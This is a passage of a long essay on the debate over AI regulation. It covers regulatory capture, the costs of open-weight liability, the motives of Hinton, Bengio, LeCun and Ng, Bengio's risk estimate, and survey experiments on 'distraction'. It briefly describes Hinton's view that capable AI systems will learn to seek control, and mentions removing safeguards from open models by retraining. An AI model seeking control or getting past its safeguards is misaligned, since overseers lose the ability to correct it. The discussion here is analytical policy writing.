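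Bruce Yandle returned to the theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), where he argued that lasting regulation needs both the Baptists, who supply a moral case that voters can accept, and the bootleggers, who supply money and political effort. The Baptists also help to enforce the rule afterwards, so the bootleggers don't have to. The two groups need not coordinate, and the Baptists may not know whom they are helping.

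Yandle's examples from environmental law show that the details of a rule determine who profits. A 1977 American law required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers, which clean the smoke, even if the plant burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because new plants could no longer avoid the expense by burning cleaner coal from western competitors.

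Logging restrictions to protect the northern spotted owl had a similar effect in the early 1990s. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its land, but the rules also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. Timber prices rose sharply, and the company's first-quarter earnings increased 81 per cent in a year to $86.6 million.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the theory to AI in June 2023, four months before Ng's interview, in a section of his essay *AI Will Save the World* called "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI". According to a same-day report by SiliconANGLE (2023), his Baptists are the people spreading a moral panic, and his bootleggers are those who take advantage of the hysteria.

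Andreessen also called the warnings a panic, which Yandle's theory does not require, since its Baptists may be right about the harm. Dirty smoke is bad for people, and leaving a forest unlogged protects owls, whoever makes money from it. Evidence about lobbyists cannot establish that the warnings are a panic, because that is a claim about AI.

If Hinton and Bengio are the Baptists in the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation, their sincerity does not refute LeCun's charge, because the Baptists in that theory are sincere. The charge depends on whether companies want the particular rules that the two scientists recommend. Hinton thinks companies will resist spending on safety. At the Collision conference in Toronto, he argued that only governments are powerful enough to make big companies invest significant sums in safety experiments (Web Summit's *Governments should force AI firms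 to run 'lots of safety experiments'*). He has since said that "short-term profits" drive research for the companies' owners, according to Fortune.

His account is consistent with Ng's if companies support rules that burden their rivals and oppose rules that cost them money. For example, a company might welcome a licence that it can easily get but fight a requirement to pay for years of experiments.

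The theory also applies to opponents of regulation. Academics who defend open research for the good of science can help a company that profits from publishing its models and does not want to be held responsible for their misuse. Lobbying from 2023 to 2026 left a substantial record of which companies asked for what.

### How a rule can favour a large company

Ng's and LeCun's argument depends partly on the fact that fixed compliance costs take up a larger share of a small developer's budget. In an invented example, a law requires all developers of language models to hire auditors, keep records and apply for a licence, which costs each of them $2 million a year. A small laboratory with a research budget of $20 million must spend 10 per cent of it on compliance, while a company with a budget of $20 billion must spend 0.01 per cent.

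The large company might even come out ahead. If several small rivals give up because of the law, and this raises the company's profit by $50 million a year, it gains $48 million after paying its own costs. Its executives would then have reason to support the law even if they thought it did not improve safety.

Legislators can reverse this result by setting a size threshold. If the law covers only developers that spend more than $100 million a year on research, the small laboratory pays nothing and the large company still pays its $2 million. Musk made a similar point when he replied to Ng that the risk came from supercomputer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage".

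That October, Hinton, Bengio and their 22 co-authors proposed that companies devote a third of their AI research budgets to safety. Under such a rule, every company would spend the same share, and the largest firms would spend by far the most money.

| Invented rule | Laboratory with a $20 million budget | Company with a $20 billion budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of $2 million for every developer | $2 million (10%) | $2 million (0.01%) |
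| The same cost, but only for budgets above $100 million | Nothing | $2 million (0.01%) |
| A third of the budget for safety | About $6.7 million (33%) | About $6.7 billion (33%) |

The arithmetic therefore supports Ng's objection to universal licensing, but not a general claim that safety rules favour large companies. A threshold does, however, give a laboratory just below it a reason to stop growing, although in this example crossing it would cost only 2 per cent of the laboratory's budget. If legislators define the threshold by the computation used to train a model, it will cover smaller and smaller firms as computing gets cheaper, unless someone keeps raising it. On 1 November 2023 LeCun wrote that regulating products was fine, and necessary for uses such as driver assistance, but that he opposed regulating research and development, particularly with "arbitrary limits on computation levels".

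Developers of open-weight models have another reason to object, which a threshold does not remove. A law that holds developers responsible for what others do with their models is difficult for a closed company to comply with and close to impossible for an open one. A closed company keeps its model on its own computers, so it can watch how customers use it, close a criminal's account and correct a fault for everyone at once. An open company can do none of this once it has published its model's parameters. Anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer may never find out.

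Suppose a criminal modifies a published model to commit a huge fraud, and a court orders the original developer to pay $500 million. A company with a $20 billion budget could pay, but a laboratory with $20 million would close. Even if the chance of such a judgment were only one in 1,000 each year, an average annual cost of $500,000, the laboratory would be risking closure. It would also have earned nothing from most of its model's users.

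Exempting small developers would not fully protect them, because many depend on models that larger companies publish. In a Google memo leaked in 2023, the author complained that open-source developers were doing things with $100 and a 13-billion-parameter model that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. Costs that low are possible only when another organisation has already paid to train the model being adapted. If liability made Meta stop publishing its models, an exemption would be of little use to a small firm whose business was built on them.

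The memo also gives the suspicion of Google a factual basis, since at least one person there saw open models as serious competition, but it does not show that Google responded by spreading fear of extinction.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to establish liability for developers of large AI models. VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown* reports that Hinton endorsed the bill and LeCun rebuked its supporters the next day. Hinton's support counts against any theory that he favours whatever suits large companies, because liability would make them pay for the damage their own models do. It is consistent with LeCun's narrower complaint, because developers who publish their models' weights are the least able to control that damage.

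### The case for open weights and the replies to it

Advocates of open-weight models think that publishing them does more good than harm, whatever large companies may want. One benefit is that outside researchers who have a model's parameters can examine how it works and look for faults without asking the developer's permission. In his July 2024 essay, Bengio wrote that publishing current systems was plausibly doing more good than harm to safety, because academics could study them and the systems did not yet seem powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

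Open models also compete with closed ones. A business that can run a free model on its own computers does not have to send private data to a supplier or accept the supplier's prices. The Google memo described open models as faster, more customisable, more private and, for their size, more capable.

LeCun cares most about who controls information. He expects AI systems to become a store of all human knowledge and culture, and people to get almost all their information through them. He wrote to Tegmark that if a few companies on the American west coast and in China own those systems, those companies will control everyone's "entire digital diet", with consequences for democracy and cultural diversity. He wants people everywhere to contribute to AI platforms as they do to Wikipedia, and does not think they will if one company owns the platform.

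Hinton mocked the case for openness the same day he answered Ng. "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer", he wrote, adding that the good guys would always have bigger ones than the bad guys. He was parodying the argument that good people with powerful AI will defeat bad people with it because the good outnumber the bad. The comparison is lopsided, because nuclear weapons have few peaceful uses and language models have many. But it also understates Hinton's worry, because a bomb requires rare materials and a factory, whereas copying a model costs almost nothing.

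Bengio argued that a well-meaning owner may not be able to make a highly capable AI system behave well, so having many good owners does not guarantee many good systems. He also argued that the larger side does not always win. An attacker can develop a biological weapon in secret and release it all at once, and it then spreads while the defenders are still looking for a cure. Human attackers hesitate to use such weapons because they might die too, but an AI system trying to eliminate humanity would not have that reason to hesitate.

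Bengio asks whether it would be wise to publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. He thinks anyone who says no should think twice about publishing the parameters of a machine with human-level abilities. He calls the question painful because he has worked in a field that advanced by sharing its results. As an early warning, he cites a study from the Swiss university EPFL in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than ordinary humans when it had information from the other person's Facebook page. Someone could train an open model further on millions of conversations to make it even more persuasive.

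Defenders of openness reply that people misuse closed models too, often by wording prompts to get past the safeguards. Bengio agrees, but he says that attacks on open models are much easier to find and that developers cannot fix a model once they have published it. Open-weight developers also cite their inability to fix published models when they argue that they should not be liable for something they cannot control. Bengio thinks it is a reason for someone other than the developer to decide whether to release a model.

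He asks whether that decision belongs to the heads of companies or to "democratically chosen governments", and considers the answer obvious for anyone who believes in democracy. LeCun's distinction between products and research doesn't settle the matter. With a closed model, a regulator can step in after the research, when a company offers a product. But when a laboratory publishes a model's parameters, the research result is already available to everyone. A government allowed to regulate only products would be too late to stop a dangerous release.

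LeCun trusts developers more than Bengio does. He told Tegmark that anyone who wants to regulate research is assuming that the researchers and their organisations are "incompetent, reckless, self-destructive, or evil", and that this assumption is wrong. Bengio's objection doesn't depend on that assumption. He cites fossil fuel companies' effect on the climate and the drug thalidomide as cases where profit and the public interest diverged. He adds that when the risks are very uncertain, developers can easily persuade themselves that they will solve the safety problem in time. LeCun's trust in developers is also hard to reconcile with his accusation that the heads of three leading companies were trying to capture their regulators. He relies on competition, democracy and product regulation to keep developers honest, and competition depends on open models surviving.

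Bengio doubts that openness would spread power as widely as LeCun hopes. Adapting a published model takes expertise, and the cost of training the most advanced systems is growing exponentially, so very few organisations are likely to be able to train them. Those few would have immense power even if they gave some models away. He therefore proposes that governments force them to accept what he calls multistakeholder governance, in which people from civil society, independent science and the international community would join the companies' own members on their boards. The companies would have to be open about what their systems can do, and trustworthy outside researchers could examine the code under technical controls that stop them from taking it.

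A company seeking regulatory capture would be unlikely to ask for Bengio's proposal, because it would lose some control over its own decisions. The proposal is therefore a strong answer to the suggestion that he wants to protect incumbents, but a weaker one to LeCun's warning about what legislators might do with Bengio's arguments. The companies' lobbyists would have good reason to push legislators to adopt the limits on publication and leave out the outside board members. If legislators did so, the result would be close to the one LeCun fears.

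### LeCun's statements since 2023

A year after the quarrel, Ng widened his charge in his next Halloween letter, *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He wrote that some AI scientists and developers had direct incentives to create fear. He argued that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors, including developers of open-weight models, and that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors (The Batch).

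LeCun's language about company leaders became harsher. While still at Meta, he wrote on Threads that Amodei was a "doomer" who nevertheless kept working on human-level AI, and that he was either "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or had a "huge superiority complex", according to The Decoder. LeCun had already made the accusation of superiority in 2023. The accusation of dishonesty or corruption was new, and came close to the charge of lying that he had declined to make that year. He directed it at Amodei, not at Hinton or Bengio.

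In November 2025 LeCun again criticized Anthropic, which had reported a large cyberattack in which, it said, AI did almost everything without human oversight. The US senator Chris Murphy had called for tougher regulation, and LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into supporting rules that would shut out open-source competitors. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as The Decoder reports in *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. The dispute was about a reported cyberattack and did not involve Hinton, Bengio or extinction.

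LeCun had left Meta and founded a company by the time he spoke at the United Nations' Open Source Week in 2026. Belshaw (2026) published a transcript of his remarks in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. LeCun repeated his warning that a handful of companies would come to control what people know. He called limiting access to AI for security reasons "medieval obscurantism" and compared it to limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century.

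In that speech, he dismissed the dangers of cyberattacks and recipes for biological weapons as overstated. He attributed the exaggeration to "some people in the industry and academia", and said that he disagreed with "some of my friends". The friends probably include Hinton and Bengio, though he named neither. He did not accuse anyone of exaggerating for profit. In his introduction, Belshaw offers his own interpretation that the fears are probably meant to destroy open-source alternatives through regulation.

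LeCun also described a way to share the cost of training. Project Tapestry, which he started with colleagues at the non-profit AI Alliance, invites universities, companies and governments to train one large model together. Each participant trains on its own data with its own computers and shares only the parameters, so a country can contribute its books and archives without handing them over. Anyone can then adapt the finished model. If the project works, it will weaken Bengio's argument that only a few organisations can build the most advanced systems. LeCun admitted that people will use whichever system is best, so the shared model must match the closed ones. The project would not address Bengio's other objection, that nobody can recall a model after publishing it.

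LeCun told the audience that he had tried to persuade Meta's leaders to play an important part in such an effort, but "that didn't quite fly". His experience supports Bengio's doubts about relying on a large company's willingness to share. Tapestry also has corporate backers. LeCun listed Nvidia, AMD and Intel among the participants, and companies that sell chips would benefit if every country trained models.

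## What Hinton and Bengio say moved them, and what each side stands to gain

Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hinton attributes the change largely to something he learned about computers while still at Google. Bengio says he had to redo a forecast because of ChatGPT, and then spent months trying to accept the result. People can give flattering accounts of their own motives, so it helps to compare both accounts with what the two men had to gain, and to consider what their accusers had to gain.

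### Hinton's discovery about digital computers

For 50 years Hinton assumed that computer models would improve as they became more like the brain. Towards the end of his time at Google, he was looking for a way to run large language models on analogue hardware, using 30 watts instead of megawatts. While doing so, he became convinced that digital computers have an advantage no brain can have, which he explained to the journalist Nicholas Thompson in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024).

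A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next. Digital computers carry out the same instructions in the same way, so engineers can run thousands of copies of one network, each on different data. Each copy computes how its data would change the weights. The computers then average these changes and apply the result to every copy.

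Suppose one weight is 2.4. Training on one copy's data would raise it to 2.5, while training on another's would leave it unchanged. Both copies adopt the average, 2.45, so each learns from data it never processed. With 10,000 copies, the network can learn from 10,000 times as much data as a single copy could process in the same time.

Brains cannot share knowledge by copying connection strengths, because no two are wired alike and one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, calls this kind of analogue computation "mortal". It exploits the quirks of one piece of hardware, so the knowledge dies with that hardware unless a younger machine learns to imitate the older one's outputs. Education also works by imitation, which is slow. In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post,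 Hinton estimated that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information and that people exchange perhaps 10 bits a second, while copies of a model exchange trillions.

He was also struck by how much knowledge the models held for their size. At the EmTech Digital conference on 3 May 2023, he said that models such as GPT-4 had about a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in a human brain, yet probably held a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. He suspected that backpropagation, which traces a network's error backwards through its layers and adjusts each weight to reduce that error, might be a much better way of learning than the brain's.

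Two demonstrations added to his alarm. PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long treated as a sign of real understanding. He also gave GPT-4 a puzzle about a house with white, blue and yellow rooms. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 suggested painting the blue rooms yellow, according to Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, a transcript of the talk.

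Sharing weights is ordinary engineering, and it explains how a model can absorb far more text than any person could read. It does not show that the model will make good use of what it absorbs, or that it will try to take control. An EmTech audience member asked whether progress would level off once models had used up the available data. Hinton called this "a ray of hope", but he expected images and video to supply plenty more data.

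Hinton's account of how AI systems learn doesn't by itself show that they are dangerous, so he needs a separate argument for that. He thinks people will let AI systems set their own intermediate goals, and that a capable system will learn that gaining control helps with almost any other goal. He told Thompson that he and LeCun disagreed mainly about how intelligent the models already were, since LeCun "thinks a cat's more intelligent."

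### Hinton's reasons for leaving Google

Hinton has repeatedly played down newspaper accounts, which often presented his departure as a sacrifice for the sake of speaking out. At EmTech he mentioned his age first, saying that he was 75, his memory was getting worse and he forgot things when he programmed. A professor he respected had also urged him to speak publicly because people would listen to him.

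In 2025 Hinton said he had left Google mainly to retire, and had chosen the date so that he could speak freely at the conference. That July he called the story of the honest scientist who had to leave Google "a myth", according to Business Today (2025). In December he said he had always planned to retire at 75 (Zhao, 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*).

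These explanations are compatible, and Hinton gave his age as a reason in the first week, so it was not a later addition. But they make his resignation weaker evidence than he suggested when he used it to answer Ng, because he gave up little by resigning from a job he was about to leave anyway.

Hinton's regret was also milder than the headlines suggested. He told the EmTech audience that the New York Times reporter had tried very hard to make him say he had regrets, and that he had finally admitted to "maybe slight regrets". Fortune (2023) reported that he consoled himself in the Times interview with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. He made much the same point in December 2025, when he told Zhao that without him AI might have arrived "a week or two" later. He distinguished guilt over something a person knew was wrong at the time, which he did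 not feel, from regret with hindsight.

### Bengio's forecast and his grandchild

Bengio first reacted to ChatGPT by looking for its failures. He found incoherent answers, which suggested that it was still poor at deliberate reasoning, or "system 2" thinking in psychologists' terms. Within a month or two, however, he had concluded, to his surprise, that the best systems had largely mastered language and could essentially pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough that people mistake it for a human.

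The surprise worried him more because he had spent over two years on a new way of training large networks that might supply the missing reasoning. As far as he could tell, GPT-4 had improved mainly because OpenAI had used more computing power and more or better data. If his method or someone else's could add that reasoning, human-level AI might be close, so he brought his forecast forward.

The new date changed how Bengio saw Stuart Russell's argument about losing control, which had not altered his research in 2019. Even earlier, he had supervised a master's student, David Krueger, who was very concerned about the subject, but Bengio had not paid much attention. He told the journalist Garrison Lovely that once his timeline changed, the conclusion was like "one plus one equals two", because nobody knew how to make such an AI safe and it might arrive in five years. Lovely published the interview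 in Obsolete as *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*.

Accepting this took Bengio all winter and much of the spring. TIME describes his reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral" and quotes him comparing it to being told, after a lifetime of believing he had acted well, that he had been building a bomb. In August 2023 he wrote that he often thought of his 20-month-old grandchild. He said he could not rationally dismiss the possibility of a catastrophe, though on some days he wished he could brush the thought away.

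Bengio thinks the same discomfort helps explain why experts disagree. Most people want to see themselves as good, and researchers also want to feel their work is useful. When an argument implies that their work may be very destructive, they are tempted to ignore the argument or look for a reassuring reply. He says he did this himself for years.

Bengio's explanation of his own past is believable because it is unflattering. It is much less useful against his opponents. LeCun might reject the argument because it threatens his life's work, or because he finds it weak after examining it, and an outsider cannot tell which from the rejection alone. Personal feelings can also lead someone to overestimate a danger, for example if he fears for a grandchild. Bengio acknowledges that he probably has biases too, and asks people on both sides to avoid overconfident claims.

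Bengio has not always followed his own advice. When Lovely mentioned critics who call the risk speculative, Bengio replied, "I think it's dishonest." He argued, fairly, that nobody can collect statistics on human extinctions, so people have to speculate about dangers that have not yet occurred. That answers the criticism, but it doesn't show that the critics are dishonest.

Bengio accepts that scientists should not claim more than they can support, but he separates that from what decision-makers should do. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought there was perhaps a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear chain reaction, and considered it conservative to play the possibility down. His colleague Leo Szilard thought it conservative to assume that it would happen and take precautions. Bengio sides with Szilard about precautions.

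### What each side has to gain

Hinton made his money from AI long before he warned about it. He has a son with learning difficulties, and he wanted several million dollars to make sure his son would never be homeless. An academic salary would not provide that much, and he found there was no money in teaching an online course for Coursera, a company Ng had co-founded. So when Hinton was 65, he and two students auctioned their company, which Google bought for $44 million.

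Hinton gave his warnings ten years after the sale, so it cannot have rewarded him for them, but he still has money in the industry. Radical Ventures, an investor in Cohere, names him among that company's backers. When a reporter at EmTech asked whether he would keep the investment, Hinton said he would, partly because the people at Cohere were his friends and partly because he expected large language models to be very helpful.

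If Hinton's warnings were meant to increase the value of Cohere, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, did not seem to welcome them. In June 2023 he told the *Financial Times* that fears of extinction were overblown and distracted people from "real risks with this technology", according to Fortune (2023). Cohere, which Oracle and Nvidia had recently backed, sells language models to businesses, and Gomez may have thought that frightened customers buy less. He has his own interest in calling the fears overblown, but his reaction makes it hard to assume that everyone who sells AI profits from fear of it.

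Hinton has also said that people who take a company's money cannot help being influenced by its interests. The remark also applies to his own decade at Google, and he still speaks of the company more gently than of its competitors. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton believed Google had done nothing wrong in developing AI. In 2025 Hinton said that Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, "really wants to do something about" misuse. Asked whether he trusted Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, he pointed out that he had already called them oligarchs.

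Besides having connections with Microsoft and IBM, Bengio co-founded Element AI, a Montreal start-up that the American software company ServiceNow bought in 2020. His larger interest now is LawZero, a non-profit laboratory he launched in June 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing its own goals. LawZero started with about $30 million from donors including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy.

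LawZero partly supports Ng's complaint that non-profits can raise money from the fear of extinction. If its donors stopped believing in the danger, Bengio would probably have trouble paying its researchers. Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute had worried about AI for years, so they were hardly neutral donors. But Bengio had been warning for two years before LawZero existed, and he already had researchers and funds as the head of a large institute. The donations therefore better explain how he can keep working on the problem than why he began.

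The warnings have also brought both men influence. Royle (2023) reported in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* that Musk and the White House asked Hinton for advice within days of his resignation. In November 2023 Bengio accepted a commission to lead the first international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. Neither man was obscure before the warnings, though, and Bengio had already sought to influence AI policy on other subjects. He helped produce the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018 and led an international working group on the subject from 2020 to 2022.

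LeCun had an obvious interest when he accused other companies of capturing their regulators. A restriction on open weights would have hurt Meta, his employer, more than its competitors. Since leaving, he has run Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company based on his belief that language models, the technology that frightens Hinton, will not lead to human-level intelligence. Investors put about $1 billion into it in March 2026. But by 2019, well before Meta released Llama or he had a company to finance, LeCun had dismissed the danger of an AI takeover.

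Ng's courses, his investment firm AI Fund and the companies it starts all depend on people wanting to learn and use AI. When he complained that fear was keeping students away from the subject, he was also describing a loss of potential customers. Since April 2024 he has sat on the board of Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. He has continued to criticize companies that ask for burdensome rules, even though that criticism applies to Anthropic.

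The ethics scholars have less money at stake. Gebru's institute began in 2021 with $3.7 million from charitable foundations interested in the harms she studies, including MacArthur and Ford. Mitchell went to work for Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models and would lose business if governments restricted them. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna published a book in 2025, *The AI Con*, whose sales depend on readers' doubts about AI. All of them benefit from public attention, which attracts foundations and publishers, and they would lose some of it if the public came to think of AI harm mainly as extinction. Gebru and Mitchell also lost their jobs at Google in disputes that began with their criticism, so they lost more by speaking out than Hinton did.

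### Demands that run against the laboratories

Most of what Hinton and Bengio have asked for would cost the leading laboratories money or restrict what they can do. In October 2025 both signed the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute. Its signatories called for a ban on developing AI that would surpass humans at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. OpenAI and its rivals were openly trying to build such systems. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, but were not among the new statement's initial signatories.

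This was a considerable change for Hinton. At EmTech he had said that halting development might be rational but would never happen, and that it was "silly to sign petitions saying please stop now." In 2025 he signed one that went much further than the six-month pause he had declined to support.

OpenAI began as a non-profit and later planned to free its business from the non-profit's control. In April 2025 Hinton joined former employees and others in an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. OpenAI announced the following month that the non-profit would keep control, and completed a revised restructuring in October. In June 2026 Hinton said that someone with stock options who wanted to make a trillion dollars quickly would "just build a huge computer and get on with it" (Fortune, 2026). He said a person who cared about humanity's future would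 make many smaller bets on building better-behaved systems.

Bengio went further than Hinton when he told Lovely that it should be a crime, as human cloning is, to work towards AI systems that are designed to have their own interests and are capable of overpowering people. He also wanted developers to bear safety costs like those of drug companies. Yet he was more generous about the laboratories' motives than LeCun or Ng were. He first suggested that they were pursuing superintelligence because it might make them "super, super rich", then added that many of the people involved understood the danger and hoped to have the benefits without it.

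No company would hire advocates to demand that governments ban its main project or obstruct its restructuring, so these demands are the best evidence that neither man speaks for the laboratories. But the laboratories would not necessarily lose from every law the two men inspired. A ban on more powerful systems could even suit companies that already lead, because it would stop smaller rivals from overtaking them.

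### What a motive can prove

A person's interests have no bearing on whether his argument is valid. A clear example is a calculation in Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which readers can do for themselves. Bengio asks them to estimate four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately order it to do something catastrophic.
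- C: if A is true, someone will make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with human ones.
- D: even after B or C, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The estimated risk is then P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. Estimates of 50, 20, 30 and 90 per cent for A, B, C and D give 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.1, or 2.2 per cent. Lowering the estimate for A to 5 per cent and keeping the others gives 0.22 per cent. The calculation does not depend on who LawZero's donors are, so a critic has to show that B and C are not independent or that one of the estimates is wrong.

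But most people don't know what number to put on A, so they borrow an expert's estimate, and then it matters whether they can trust the expert. Much of Hinton's and Bengio's influence comes from people relying on them in this way. The professor who urged Hinton to speak cited Hinton's reputation as the reason, and in a telephone interview after winning the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, Hinton said he hoped the award would make people take him more seriously. He cannot object to questions about his financial interests when he has invited people to believe him partly because of who he is.

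Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real. She hears a warning from a lobbyist who would give it whether or not he believed it. She learns nothing from it, so her estimate should stay at 5 per cent. Then she hears the same warning from a scientist who, she thinks, is three times as likely to give it if the danger is real as if it is not. Her estimate should rise to about 14 per cent. Exposing a lobbyist's motives is therefore a reason to ignore his warning, but not a reason to think the danger less likely than she did before she heard it. The same applies to reassurance from someone whose employer wants to avoid regulation.

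Hinton's resignation makes him look more like a scientist than a lobbyist. After May 2023 he no longer spoke as a Google employee, and he didn't need a new career. But his resignation doesn't show that his judgement is good. In 2016 he predicted that by 2021 AI would be much better than doctors at interpreting medical images. In 2024 he told Thompson that he had been wrong, partly because he had overestimated short-term progress, and that it would take another five to ten years. He could have made that mistake without any financial motive, and he could make a similar one about superintelligence.

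Hinton's resignation doesn't answer LeCun's charge of "inadvertently helping" either, because a company can quote a retired scientist as easily as an employed one, and his independence makes the quotation more useful. LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the same body of work, and he thinks his friends are mistaken. A listener who trusts Hinton and Bengio because they helped invent deep learning has the same reason to trust LeCun, and has to look at their arguments about AI to choose between them.

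## Whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms

The ethics scholars and Bengio disagreed about whether fear of extinction takes attention from present harms, but neither side had tested the claim. It is now called the distraction hypothesis, and there is some evidence about it. It could be true of individuals, who might worry less about biased software after reading about human extinction. It could also be true of institutions such as newspapers, foundations and parliaments, which have limited pages, grants and hearings. It could be true of one and not the other. For example, voters might still care about wrongful arrests while a legislature spends its only AI hearing of the year on superintelligence.

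### Three experiments with news headlines

The best evidence about individuals comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. Study 1, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

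In each study, one group read five headlines, each with a short text below it, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read five about immediate risks, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely it was to cause the problem or be capable of causing it, from 1 to 5. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up a harm's probability with its severity, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened, both from 1 to 10. Study 3 included all three measures.

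The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on each scale, with the adjusted P value in brackets.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.005) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability to cause existential risks (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability to cause immediate risks (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.005) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
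| Capability to cause immediate risks (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

A P value is the probability of getting a result at least this far from zero if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and even if the headlines had no effect on anything, three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). The adjusted values account for the number of hypotheses tested.

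The headlines alarmed people and made them think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If the distraction hypothesis were right, their ratings of immediate risks should have fallen, but six of the seven estimates rose. Most of these increases are too small to distinguish from chance, but the one in Study 1 is not, and it suggests that fear of extinction can make people slightly more worried about AI's other harms.

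The remaining estimate supports the critics. In Study 2, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower. The P value was below 0.005 before adjustment and 0.051 after, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Missing the threshold by 0.001 is little reason to dismiss the result.

Replication is a better test, and the fall in Study 2 did not recur in Study 3. Study 3 instead estimated a rise of 0.11 points. The unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. However, half the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, so Study 3 could not have reproduced an effect confined to Britain. Study 2 also had each participant rate one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas Study 3 had participants rate them all.

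The article's title is therefore a little too strong. In their results, Hoes and Gilardi write more cautiously that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction, and the figures support that wording.

In Study 3, every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than an existential catastrophe, including the group that had just read about catastrophe. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) found the same ordering when 400 American voters and about 120 AI researchers rated 18 risks. Both groups considered existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, such as financial instability or loss of privacy, but more damaging if they occurred. People who already think extinction is improbable have less reason to drop their other worries when they hear about it. But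 the survey measured concern at only one time, so it cannot show whether one concern had displaced another.

### What five headlines cannot show

Participants in these experiments read the headlines once and answered questions in the same survey. Hinton and Bengio have repeated their warnings for years, and the effect of hearing them many times could be larger or wear off.

By February 2024, newspapers had been reporting the warnings for nine months, so many people in the control group had presumably heard them. The experiments therefore measured only the effect of five more headlines. If the earlier publicity had already made everyone less concerned about bias, the groups would have started from the same lowered level, and comparing them would not have revealed the drop.

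Rating scales also let people avoid choosing between risks, which is the choice that worries the critics. A participant can rate both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten, but someone with ten minutes to read the news has to choose what to read. Outside an experiment, an article about superintelligence may also replace one about facial recognition without readers knowing. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks and invited some to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

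### Which warnings people find compelling

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions and saw each message about three times on average. Each question showed four messages and asked for the most and the least compelling, so participants could not rate them all highly.

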